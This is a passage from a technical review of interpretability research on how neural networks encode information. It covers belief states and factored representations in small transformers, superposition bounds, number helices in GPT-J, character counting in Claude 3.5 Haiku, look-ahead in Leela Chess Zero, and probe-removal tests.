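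## What do artificial tasks with a known minimum dimension show?

Every comparison so far depended on somebody's list of features. Artificial data removes that dependence, because an experimenter who writes the process that generates the data can calculate what an ideal predictor must track and how many dimensions each way of encoding it takes. The experimenter can then check whether the dimension of a trained network's activations matches one of those numbers.

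### Belief states

Mess3 is a hidden Markov model with three hidden states, A, B and C, and a symbol for each. At every step the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The new state then emits its own symbol with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. An observer who sees only the symbols starts by assigning each state a probability of one third. If the first symbol is A, the probabilities of A, B and C become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and after a second A they are about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13).

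In general, write the belief as a row of probabilities η, and let T(x) be the matrix whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting symbol x. After x, the new belief is

η × T(x), divided by the sum of its entries.

The belief contains all the information from the past that helps predict the future, so two histories with the same belief lead to the same predictions. Since the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle. The beliefs after all possible histories form a fractal pattern in that triangle. A 2024 study found the same pattern in a linear projection of a transformer's activations.

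### Five processes in one token

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five processes side by side to see how a network encodes several beliefs at once. Three were copies of Mess3, and two were copies of Bloch Walk, which has four symbols and whose belief is a point in a disk. At each step, the five symbols together determined one of 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 tokens. A small transformer learned to predict the next token in sequences of eight. Nothing in the training data showed that each token stood for five separate symbols.

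The network could encode its beliefs in two ways:

- A joint encoding treats the five processes as one big process. If process n has a state of dimension d_n, the combined state has d_1 × d_2 × ... × d_5 entries. One constraint (for probabilities, that they sum to 1) removes a dimension. With five three-dimensional states this leaves 3^5 − 1 = 242.
- A factored encoding keeps a separate belief for each process, in its own subspace. Each belief loses one dimension to its own constraint, so the total is (d_1 − 1) + ... + (d_5 − 1) = 5 × 2 = 10.

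When the processes are independent, every entry of the joint belief is a product of entries from the five separate beliefs. The ten numbers that describe the separate beliefs therefore determine all 242 that describe the joint belief, so the factored encoding loses no information. The joint encoding is a curved ten-dimensional surface that spans 242 linear dimensions. Both encodings have an intrinsic dimension of 10, so only their linear dimension can distinguish them. Ten is also the minimum dimension for any vector from which linear probes can recover all five beliefs exactly.

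As with the twenty signs, an informed analyst would list just ten columns, so the ratio of 242 to 10 doesn't show that the network improves on a good list of features. The experiment tests whether the network learns this short list in training without being given it.

It largely did. Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the activations. Before training, it took about 100 directions to explain 95% of the variance. That number dropped below 10 early in training and settled at about 11. The joint encoding would have needed 135.

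However, the main network was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for the joint encoding even at the 95% threshold. A version of width 480 is more informative because it had room for all 242 dimensions but still used close to the factored number. Sequences of 33 and 101 tokens gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues also checked whether each process had a subspace of its own. They held the symbols of four processes fixed, varied those of the fifth, subtracted the average activation for each fixed setting, and found the principal components of what remained. The dimensions for the five processes added up to 14, compared with 12 for the pooled data. They take this near-equality as a sign that the subspaces are perpendicular, but the dimensions would also add up if the subspaces met at other angles. Their other measure, the average squared cosine of the angles between two subspaces, is better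 evidence. It fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of processes, though only for the first two components of each.

The separation begins in the token embeddings. After training, they had only about 12 important directions, which is the number needed to represent the five symbols separately (two for each Mess3 and three for each Bloch Walk).

### How much does the output layer force?

The dimension counts come from the output of the last block, where there is another reason to expect a small number. After that block, the network applies only a normalisation and a linear map, and the result has to be the logarithm of each token's probability, up to a constant. For independent processes, a token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. The correct outputs for all 432 tokens therefore vary in at most 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12 directions.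 About 12 dimensions would be enough in the last layer whatever the middle layers did, and the joint encoding would be of little use there.

The count still gives some evidence about the middle layers, because a transformer's residual connections would carry at least part of a joint encoding from there to the final layer unless later blocks cancelled it. Counting dimensions after each block would test for such an encoding directly.

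The objection applies less to a variant with dependent processes. The five processes formed a chain, in which each process's symbol changed how the next one behaved. The separate beliefs still suffice, because anyone who sees the token knows which symbols influenced which process. But the logarithms no longer split into five independent terms, and the correct outputs can vary in up to 35 directions. The trained network again needed only 10 directions to account for 95% of the variance.

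### When factoring loses information

Shai and colleagues then made the factored encoding inadequate by replacing some tokens with random ones. For example, suppose two hidden bits are each 0 or 1 with equal chance. A message reports both bits correctly half the time, and otherwise is one of the four possible messages at random. If the message is 00, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.625 to both bits being 0 and 0.125 to each other combination. Each bit has a 0.75 probability of being 0. Multiplying these separate probabilities gives 0.5625 instead of 0.625, because the bits are now correlated. If one bit was reported correctly, the message was probably genuine, in which case the other bit was reported correctly too. Representing the full belief takes three dimensions, compared with two for the separate beliefs.

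The experiment covered noise levels from 0.1% to 50% of tokens. At every level, the activations first collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps. With up to 5% noise, they stayed close to ten. With more noise, the dimension grew later in training as the network began to use the correlations. Even at 50% noise, the spread of variance looked more like that of the factored encoding than that of the joint one.

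Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring, even when it makes predictions somewhat less accurate. The early collapse supports this only weakly, because training may pick up the most useful directions first, and the separate beliefs improve prediction more than the correlations do. The noiseless network also dipped below ten dimensions before settling, which fits a general tendency to use few dimensions early in training.

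The effect was weaker in older architectures. A plain recurrent network of width 32 matched the factored count of 10 dimensions, but at width 64 the count rose to about 16. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a more elaborate memory, spread its variance more widely even at width 32. All of these networks stayed much closer to the factored encoding than to the joint one.

### Agents that respond to each other

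In the experiments so far, influence ran in one direction at most. *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to agents that influence each other. Each agent is a small random machine with a hidden state. It reads the other agent's last action, updates its state and then acts. The transformer receives the two actions of each step as one token and learns to predict the next.

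If the observer's initial beliefs about the two agents are independent, they remain so after every token, because the tokens reveal everything that passes between the agents. When the transformer predicts the next pair of actions, one agent has already chosen an action that hasn't appeared yet, so the belief about that agent must cover both its hidden state and its pending action. In the main experiment, this agent had two hidden states and two actions, and the other had three hidden states. The factored encoding therefore takes (3 − 1) + (2 × 2 − 1) = 5 dimensions, and the joint encoding takes 3 × 4 − 1 = 11.

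On new sequences, linear probes on the last layer recovered both agents' beliefs with an R-squared of at least 0.992. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, the R-squared was already at least 0.83 before training, and training raised it to at least 0.998. With only eight tokens in a sequence, a belief probably depends mostly on the latest token, which random weights pass on well enough. Training added the dependence on earlier tokens and cut the probes' error by a factor of 40 to 280.

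Ehrlich and colleagues arranged the agents in a ring so that the number of agents could be varied. Each agent hears its neighbour, as in the game of telephone. Each agent had three hidden states and three possible actions, so a belief about one agent has 3 × 3 − 1 = 8 dimensions. The last column of the table gives the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in the joint beliefs.

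| Agents | Factored encoding | Joint encoding | Joint encoding, 95% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 728 | 19 |
| 4 | 32 | 6,560 | 52 |
| 5 | 40 | 59,048 | 124 |

In all three cases, the trained network's component count was within one of the count for the factored beliefs. The joint beliefs would have needed 2.5 to 11 times as many components. These ratios are far smaller than the exponential gap between the second and third columns because most of the 728 or 59,048 directions carry almost no variance. With three agents, the ratio is 30 to 1 in theory but about 2.5 to 1 by the 95% rule. Changing the network's width from 60 to 240 hardly affected its count.

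The factored column is an upper limit. The network used fewer dimensions than the formula gives for agents whose beliefs never reach most of the available space. The paper also proves that any process producing pairs of symbols can be described as two agents responding to each other. This description saves dimensions only if both agents are small.

### Belief patching

Ehrlich and colleagues also tested whether the network's predictions depend on the beliefs that the probes find. Their method, belief patching, changes the belief about one agent and leaves the other alone:

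1. Fit a linear map from the two beliefs to the last-layer activations, h ≈ c + E₁b₁ + E₂b₂. This runs in the opposite direction to a probe.
2. Take a different belief b₁′ about the first agent from another sequence, and add E₁(b₁′ − b₁) to the activations.
3. Let the network finish its prediction, and compare it with what Bayes' rule gives for the beliefs b₁′ and b₂.

The score is the share of the gap that the edit closes,

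1 − (distance from the edited prediction to the target) / (distance from the original prediction to the target),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The edits closed about 98% of the gap. This leaves out the cases in which the old and new beliefs gave nearly the same prediction, about a quarter of the total. Blends of the old and new beliefs also worked, closing 81–99% of the gap.

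The direction of the fit in step 1 was crucial because a probe's weights sometimes pick out weak directions that correlate with the belief but have little effect on the output. In these networks, the directions that the probes read were nearly perpendicular to those along which the beliefs moved the activations, with an average overlap of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Patching shows that the output depends on these directions. The edit comes after the last block, when only the normalisation and the linear map remain, so it doesn't show whether the network uses the beliefs to compute later ones.

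The edits also failed in some cases. When one of the agents was a two-state process called the simple nonunifilar source, the edits closed 74% and 90% of the gap in one arrangement. In the other, they closed 69% for that agent and −41% for its partner, meaning the edit moved the partner's prediction away from the target. A modified edit that avoids disturbing the other agent's belief raised the −41% to 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know the cause. Overlap between the two agents' subspaces doesn't explain it, since the edits still worked on other pairs that overlapped as much.

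### Hiding one agent

Factoring failed when the transformer saw only one of the two agents. An observer who can't see an agent's actions has to guess them, and each guess affects what the observer should believe about both agents, so the beliefs about the two become correlated. In a process built to show this, capturing 95% of the variance in the ideal beliefs took 8 dimensions when both agents were visible and 22 when either was hidden.

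The trained networks followed the pattern loosely. Over five random versions of the process, they averaged 16 dimensions with both agents visible and 28 or 27 with one hidden, depending on which. Hiding an agent raised the count in all ten comparisons, though in one only from 10 to 12. At a threshold of 80% of the variance, there was no consistent difference. With both agents visible, the networks also used twice as many dimensions as the ideal beliefs, so the activations contained more than the beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues suggest isolating the subspace that predicts the beliefs before counting its dimensions.

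### Storing more features than dimensions

The ten belief coordinates change at almost every step, so they need ten dimensions. Features that are usually zero can share dimensions, which makes superposition possible. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculate how many features can share a given number of dimensions.

Suppose a layer of d neurons stores m features z_1 to z_m, each between −1 and 1, with at most k of them nonzero for any input. Storage is linear if feature j contributes z_j times a fixed vector a_j, so that the activations are the sum of these contributions. Reading is linear if a probe vector b_i recovers feature i as a weighted sum of the activations. The probe's output is

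z_i × (b_i · a_i) + the sum over the other features of z_j × (b_i · a_j).

The first term should equal z_i, and the rest is interference. At most k features are active, so if every overlap b_i · a_j is below ε/k, the total interference is below ε.

Random vectors achieve this. Let each a_j have entries of +1/√d or −1/√d at random, and use the same vector as the probe. Two such vectors overlap by more than μ with probability at most 2 × exp(−dμ²/2). Adding this up over all pairs shows that a set with no larger overlap exists once d reaches 4 × ln(m) / μ². With μ = ε/k, this is

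d = 4k² × ln(m) / ε².

For a million features with five active at a time and an error below 0.5, the formula gives about 5,500 neurons. A trillion features would take only twice as many, but a million features with ten active would take four times as many. The formula guarantees that the error stays below 0.5 for every possible combination of active features. On a typical input the interference partly cancels, and the error would be closer to 0.03.

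Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of vectors does much better, because any linear scheme needs a number of neurons that grows at least as fast as k² × log(m/k) / log k. Their proof uses the matrix of overlaps b_i · a_j, which has rank at most d. A low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere, and if d is too small, some probe has 2k of them. At least k of those share a sign, so they can add up to an error above ε. Giving the probe a bias and a threshold hardly reduces the number of neurons needed.

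A nonlinear decoder needs far fewer neurons. Classical results on compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements) show that a number proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough. Requiring every feature to be readable by a weighted sum therefore increases the number of neurons needed by roughly a factor of k. A network can store features linearly in so few dimensions that linear probes fail on them, although all the information is there.

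The bounds do not require a_i and b_i to point the same way. Garg and colleagues construct examples in which the two vectors are nearly perpendicular, provided they are long enough. The near-perpendicular directions that Ehrlich and colleagues measured are therefore not evidence that their probes were faulty.

### Squeezing a known program

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, provides an older example in which the representation is known before compression. It translates a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it, giving each program variable its own perpendicular subspace. This layout is easy to interpret but wastes dimensions. Lindner and colleagues then trained a linear map to compress the activations into fewer dimensions while keeping the rest of the weights fixed.

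For a program that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", the compressed model dropped variables that the output didn't need and let some of the others overlap in superposition. Counting dimensions alone wouldn't distinguish these two ways of reducing them. For a sorting program, the compressed model gave the right answers, but its activations no longer closely matched the original model's, so it may not have been implementing the known program.

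### Computing more functions than neurons

The bounds of Garg and colleagues assume that the features already exist, so they don't address whether a layer can compute more functions than it has neurons. The toy model of compressed computation has been used to test this. In it, 50 neurons have to replace negative numbers with zero for each of 100 inputs. Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so two of the 100 are active on average. A network that uses each neuron for only one function can compute 50 of the 100 functions exactly and has to ignore the rest.

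The network in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* did better than that, but only because of the unintended mixture of inputs that Bhagat and colleagues found. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, the inputs mixed because they were stored along slightly overlapping random directions and a connection carried them past the neurons straight to the output.

Removing the connection removes the mixture, but doesn't by itself produce superposition. Trained on squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained it on the fourth power of the error. This could matter because the two losses can favour different solutions. An error of 1 on one function and 0 on another gives a total squared error of 1, while an error of 0.8 on both gives 1.28, so squared error favours ignoring one function. With fourth powers,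 the totals are 1 and 0.82, which favours sharing.

When trained on the fourth power of the error, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. The standard deviation of the error across functions was 3% of its mean, compared with 100% under squared error. The best strategy without sharing had a fourth-power loss 26 times as high. Every tested exponent above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave the same kind of solution.

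They also worked out how the network does it. Each input connects with a weight of about 0.34 to a set of five to seven neurons, called its codeword, and with a weight of about −0.02 to all other neurons. A positive input therefore activates only its codeword, while a negative input silences its codeword and barely affects the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords share only about half a neuron on average, so two active inputs rarely interfere much with each other. The output weights come close to inverting the input weights.

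Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked that the codeword identifies the function by moving the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's codeword. In every case, the strongest output was then the one for the other input. They also built networks from hand-designed codewords, with three adjustable numbers: the weight inside the codeword, the weight outside it and the scale of the output. The best of these networks had a loss only 1.12 times that of the trained network.

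This is good evidence of computation in superposition, and it comes closer than the belief experiments to beating an informed list of features. The network has 50 neurons, while an exact list would need 100 columns, one per function, but the network is less accurate than such a list. For a single active input, its output averages 81% of the correct value, because shrinking every output also shrinks the interference. Using fewer dimensions also depends on having few active inputs and a loss that heavily penalizes large errors. A larger version with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons also spread its error evenly, although Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim didn't check whether it used the same codewords.

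### From artificial to natural data

Nobody can specify the hidden process that generates ordinary text, so there are no equivalents of 10 and 242 to compare with a language model's dimension. A low dimension in a language model would also be weaker evidence of a preference for factoring. The joint encoding of eight independent processes with three states each needs 6,560 dimensions, more than the 4,096 of many language models. A model of that width cannot use the full joint encoding, whether or not training favours short encodings. Shai and colleagues cite this constraint as a reason to expect factoring in the largest models.

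The experiments with hidden agents and noisy tokens suggest that the factoring would be imperfect. Text seldom records everything its sources do. A news report, for example, leaves out most of what the people in it said to one another, so a reader's beliefs about them are correlated. An ideal predictor would need extra dimensions to represent these correlations. A trained model might ignore the weaker correlations, as the small transformers did at low noise, and its dimension would then be lower because it had given up some accuracy.

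A belief that matters in every sentence needs its own dimensions, but a model can store thousands of rarely used features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. Principal components can't be used to count such features. The toy model also wasn't trained with the loss that language models use, which is based on the log-probability of the next token, and the experiments with powers of the error don't show which solution that loss would favour.

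Researchers can test a real language model against a known minimum dimension by putting the artificial data in its prompt. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* prompted models with data from single hidden Markov processes. An experimenter could instead prompt an existing model with several independent processes merged into one stream of symbols, find the subspace that predicts their beliefs, and count its dimensions as the number of processes grows. Linear growth would suggest that the model uses a factored encoding without having been trained for the task. Linear probes for the separate beliefs can never find more directions than the factored number, so counting only their directions would not be enough. Fitting the activations to the joint beliefs as well would show whether the products of the separate beliefs take up any further directions.

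## Do larger networks use the compact codes that probes find?

Researchers can find a candidate code in a network trained on ordinary text or on chess by fitting a probe or a curve, even though the minimum dimension is unknown. But as the twenty signs showed, a good fit doesn't mean that the network uses the code. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the candidate code while the network is running and measure the effect on the output.

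### Editing a subspace

Let h be an activation vector and P the projection onto a candidate subspace of k dimensions, so that Ph is the part of h inside the subspace. Three edits are common:

- Removal replaces h with h − Ph. If the network needs what the subspace holds, its output gets worse.
- Replacement takes the part inside the subspace from another input, which gives h − Ph + Ph′. The output should change as if only the encoded quantity had changed. Belief patching is a close relative of this edit.
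- Reconstruction puts a vector built from k numbers in place of h. If the output is still right, those k numbers were enough for it.

Removing many arbitrary directions also damages a network, so the experimenter repeats the edit with a random subspace of the same dimension, k. This is a weak control when k is small. In a layer of width 4,096, six random directions hold on average 0.15% of the variance, and the candidate subspace may hold far more. The k leading principal components are a stronger control because no other k directions hold more variance. If removing the candidate subspace affects the output more than removing these components, the amount of variance removed can't be the reason.

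Replacement can also succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose two neurons hold (y, 0), where y is 1 or −1, and the output depends only on the second neuron, so y does not affect the output. An experimenter who replaces the part along the diagonal (1, 1) with the part from an input of opposite sign turns (y, 0) into (0, −y). The output now depends on y, but only through a neuron that is always zero without the edit. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) cites earlier work in which subspace edits took effect through a similar dormant pathway.

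### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three language models add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J, the model they examined most closely, gets 80.5% of these sums right and reads each number as a single token. After its first layer, the leading principal component of the number vectors is roughly a straight line, and a Fourier analysis picks out patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. They therefore modelled the vector for a number a as a weighted sum of nine functions:

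a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The paper calls this a generalised helix because a line combined with a circle makes a helix. The function sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a, which leaves eight functions that contribute, so the helix spans at most eight linear dimensions. Its intrinsic dimension is 1.

To test it, they ran GPT-J on a problem a′ + b and replaced the vector on the token a′ with the helix's reconstruction of the vector for a. They measured how much this raised the logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) of the answer to a + b. For comparison, they substituted the actual vector for a, its nine leading principal components, the circles without the line, or a polynomial with nine powers of a. The table gives the average rise for addition and five other tasks, at the layer where each kind of replacement worked best.

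| Task | Actual vector | Helix | Circles only | Nine principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a / 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a / 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

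For addition, the helix restores 86% of the actual vector's effect, and the nine principal components restore 74%. The model reads from left to right, so the vector on the first number's token depends only on that number, and each layer has 100 such vectors. The nine components reproduce these vectors with less error than any other nine directions could. The helix fits them less closely but restores more of the effect because it keeps the directions that matter for addition.

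Two checks make it unlikely that the helix fits well only because nine flexible functions could fit almost anything. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the other 20%, and a helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix directions hurt addition about as much as removing the whole vector, though removing a random subspace of the same size would have been a useful control for this result.

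The principal components did better than the helix in three of the six tasks, so the number's token must contain information outside the helix that division and multiplication depend on. Eight dimensions hold most of what addition uses, but not everything the model encodes about a number.

GPT-J's representations of numbers also lie close to a straight line, but a one-dimensional probe fitted to them isn't precise enough for addition, even with an R-squared of 0.997. For the numbers 0 to 99, the missing 0.3% of variance amounts to a typical error of about 1.6. Adding two such readings gives a typical error of about 2.2, so the rounded sum would be right only about 18% of the time if the errors are roughly normal. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried adding along the line, the result was right less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J.

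The first number's helix only re-encodes part of the input, but the model has to compute the sum. Judged by the same kind of patching, a helix in a + b fits the last token's activations at some layers better than 27 principal components do. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads copy the two numbers' helices to this token, that layers 14 to 18 combine them into the helix for the sum, and that later layers read the answer from it. The combination could use the identity cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that step. The sum's helix also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with the proposal, since over 70% of its wrong numerical answers are off by exactly 10, which leaves the answer's position on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10 unchanged.

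For addition, these results support three of the four claims: the numbers are easy to read out, a few dimensions hold most of what the task needs, and the network uses those dimensions. They don't test whether the network discards anything. The helix also isn't more compact than a list of features written by an analyst who knew the periods, because that list could contain the same eight columns.

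### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next line break, a language model needs the number of characters in the line so far, the width, and the length of the next word. Tokens don't come with their lengths, so the model has to compute the character count as an intermediate quantity. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced this count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

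They wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations after an early layer over all tokens with the same character count. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve. The table lists several ways to count the dimensions of this one quantity, the character count.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Intrinsic dimension of the curve | 1 |
| Directions used by a linear probe for the count | 1 |
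| Principal components holding 95% of the variance of the averages | 6 |
| Dictionary features that track the count | 10 |
| Possible values, each with its own classifier | 150 |

The features come from a sparse dictionary similar to a sparse autoencoder. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and two or three are active at a time. Interpolating between them closely reproduces the 150 averages, so ten overlapping directions fit into about six dimensions. Dictionaries of other sizes contained similar features, but some features split into versions for different line widths, so having ten features isn't a fixed property of the model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar set of overlapping features in Gemma 3 4B, a model with public weights.

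Six dimensions is a small number for representing 150 values, but an analyst could store the count in a single column. The extra dimensions hardly help a probe. The linear probe has an R-squared of 0.985, which corresponds to an error of four or five characters, depending on how common long lines are, while the 150 classifiers together have a typical error of five.

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model would still use more than one dimension, the first of which is precision. If neighbouring counts have to be a distance δ apart to be distinguishable despite noise, a straight line needs a length of 149δ, and transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which squeezes long vectors. A curve can keep neighbours apart without making any vector long.

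The second reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width, and attention heads compare vectors by a dot product. If both quantities lie on a single axis, the product of count i and width w only grows as either one grows, with no peak where the line is nearly full. On a circle, a head can first rotate one of them by a small angle, and the dot product becomes

cos(c × (w − i − ε)),

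where c sets the scale and ε is the offset. It is largest when the line is ε characters short of its width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate the curve in this way, each with a different offset. One of them on its own couldn't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but the sum of three could.

They then removed the leading components of the averages from one early layer. This worsened the model's predictions much more than removing a random subspace of the same dimension, but only where the next token was a line break. The random subspace probably held much less variance, so the comparison alone would be weak evidence. The damage being limited to line breaks is more convincing. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace may also hold unrelated features in superposition, although they think this is less likely here because the count is active on most tokens.

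For a more precise test, they used a text whose last line had 42 characters, which left no room for the next word, "aluminum". At three adjacent layers and the last two tokens, they subtracted the average vector for 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change the model's decision about the line break. They chose six dimensions using the 95% rule, so fewer might have been enough.

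Changes to the text could also interfere with the heads. Some of the counting heads treat the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code, like the start of a line. Inserting it into the same text drew their attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break, while most of the 180 two-character strings tested had only a moderate effect.

As with the helix, the evidence shows that the code is easy to read out, has few dimensions and is used by the model, but not that other information is lost. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they made no progress with probes until the dictionary features suggested what to look for. Their first probes were one-dimensional regressions aimed at quantities that the model doesn't represent separately.

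### A future move in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network takes one position and assigns a probability to every legal move. It is a 15-layer transformer with a separate 768-dimensional vector for each of the 64 squares.

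The researchers asked whether the network, Leela, works out the move the player will make after the opponent's reply. This is the third move, counting the one to be played now as the first. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move, dropped those that a weaker network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved, which left about 22,500.

Their probe receives the square where the first move lands and looks for the square where the third will land. It gives each square s the score

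(U h_s) · (V h_t) + a constant,

where h_s is the vector on square s, h_t is the vector on the first move's landing square, and training sets the matrices U and V. After layer 12, the highest score fell on the right square 92% of the time. On an untrained copy of the network, the same kind of probe managed 15%, so it wasn't doing all the work itself. U and V have the same shape as the matrices in one of Leela's attention heads, so the probe reads at most 32 directions of each vector. That limit comes from the design of the probe, and fewer directions might be enough.

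To test whether Leela uses this information, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original position and replaced the vector on one square with the vector from the changed position. At layer 10, replacing the vector on the third move's landing square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability from 50% to 13%. The average reduction was only 0.55 for the most influential of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the two landing squares.

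They also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting the one attention weight between those two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

These experiments support the claims about readout and use, but they give only weak evidence about dimension because the patch replaced all 768 numbers on a square. The result for the single attention weight is more informative, since a head in this network passes on only 32 numbers from each square. In the puzzles where that weight matters, a message of at most 32 dimensions affects the choice of move, although the message may contain more than the future move.

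The puzzles are also unusual in that the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of them, typically to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square and found that the important attention heads differ between types. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the reply captures on the first move's square and the third move lands elsewhere. In three-move puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

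Cruz extended the probes and patches to the player's fifth and seventh moves. The fifth affected the choice of move in most types of puzzle, and probes could still find the seventh slightly better than they could on a network with random weights. Probes could also find the opponent's replies, but patching the squares where those replies landed had no clear effect unless the player's own moves landed there too. There is therefore no good evidence that the network uses the replies, though Cruz suggests that it may use them in a less direct way that patching misses.

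A network can also use a code and still give an answer that contradicts it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would choose. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output did not. In 8,648 of these puzzles, selected by criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, probes found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again lowered the log odds of the winning move, even though the network didn't ultimately choose that winning move.

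The late layers seem to favour safe moves over sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The code for the future move influenced the output in these puzzles, but something else outweighed it. A successful patch therefore supports the claim that the network uses a code, but not that the code determines the answer.

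### Refitting the probe after removal

Researchers often test whether a network uses a quantity by removing the single direction that a probe found for it. Jiang shows that the quantity may still be readable after this removal, so a network whose accuracy hardly changes may still need the quantity. Jiang tested small networks trained to track a running state, such as whether a string of bits has had an odd number of ones so far (parity) or how deeply brackets are nested.

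After removing the first probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what was left. For nesting depth in a transformer, both probes had an accuracy of 1.000. For parity in Mamba, an architecture without attention, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. Accuracy recovered even when Jiang removed every direction the first probe had used. A large drop in the network's own accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the network may have relied on one copy of a quantity that was still available elsewhere.

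In a small example from Jiang, two neurons both hold y, and the probe happens to read the first. Removing that neuron's value leaves (0, y), so y is still present and a new probe reads it from the second neuron. The network fails if later layers read the first neuron but is unaffected if they read the second.

In a better test, Jiang removed probe directions one at a time until no linear probe could beat chance or the number of removals reached a limit. For parity, this took between 66 and 100 of the 128 dimensions on average, depending on the architecture, and in several networks the probes still beat chance at the limit of 100. Most networks lost nearly all of their ability on the task when these directions were removed, but almost none when the same number of random directions were removed.

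Most of these parity results come from the last layer, where the probe's target is also the network's output. If the output stage is linear apart from a normalisation, it is nearly a linear probe itself, so it should fail once other linear probes do. The result for nesting depth in the transformer is more informative because Jiang removed the directions after the first of four layers. Removing 32 probe directions reduced the network's advantage over chance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions. This supports the claim that the network uses the information in the probe directions. Removing 100 random directions reduced the advantage by 59%, so the comparison is much less useful at that number.

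In larger pretrained models fine-tuned on parity, removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's advantage over chance and 89% of Mamba-130M's, compared with 1–2% for random directions. Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models reached the point where linear probes failed.

### What a count of k can mean

The count of 66 or more dimensions for parity, a single bit, depends on which directions the experimenter removes, so it does not show that parity occupies that many. In Jiang's example, the activations (y, y) vary only along the diagonal, and removing that one direction leaves (0, 0).

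A linear probe needs only one direction to read a single number or a yes-or-no quantity, and removing one direction is always enough to make linear probes fail. The direction to remove is the vector of covariances between each neuron and the target. Without it, no neuron or weighted sum of neurons correlates with the target, so the best linear probe has an R-squared of 0, apart from sampling error.

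A fitted probe usually points in a different direction from the covariance between the activations and the target y. Suppose one neuron holds y + n and another holds n, where n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and gets y exactly. Removing that direction leaves y + 2n, from which a new probe can still recover y if the noise is small. The covariance points along the first neuron, and removing that direction leaves only noise. Ehrlich and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in their small transformers. Jiang's counts may therefore reflect the removal procedure as much as how the networks store parity.

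Preventing linear probes from reading a quantity doesn't remove it from a nonlinear code. If an experimenter removed the covariance direction for a number on the helix, most of the circles would remain, and later layers could still use them.

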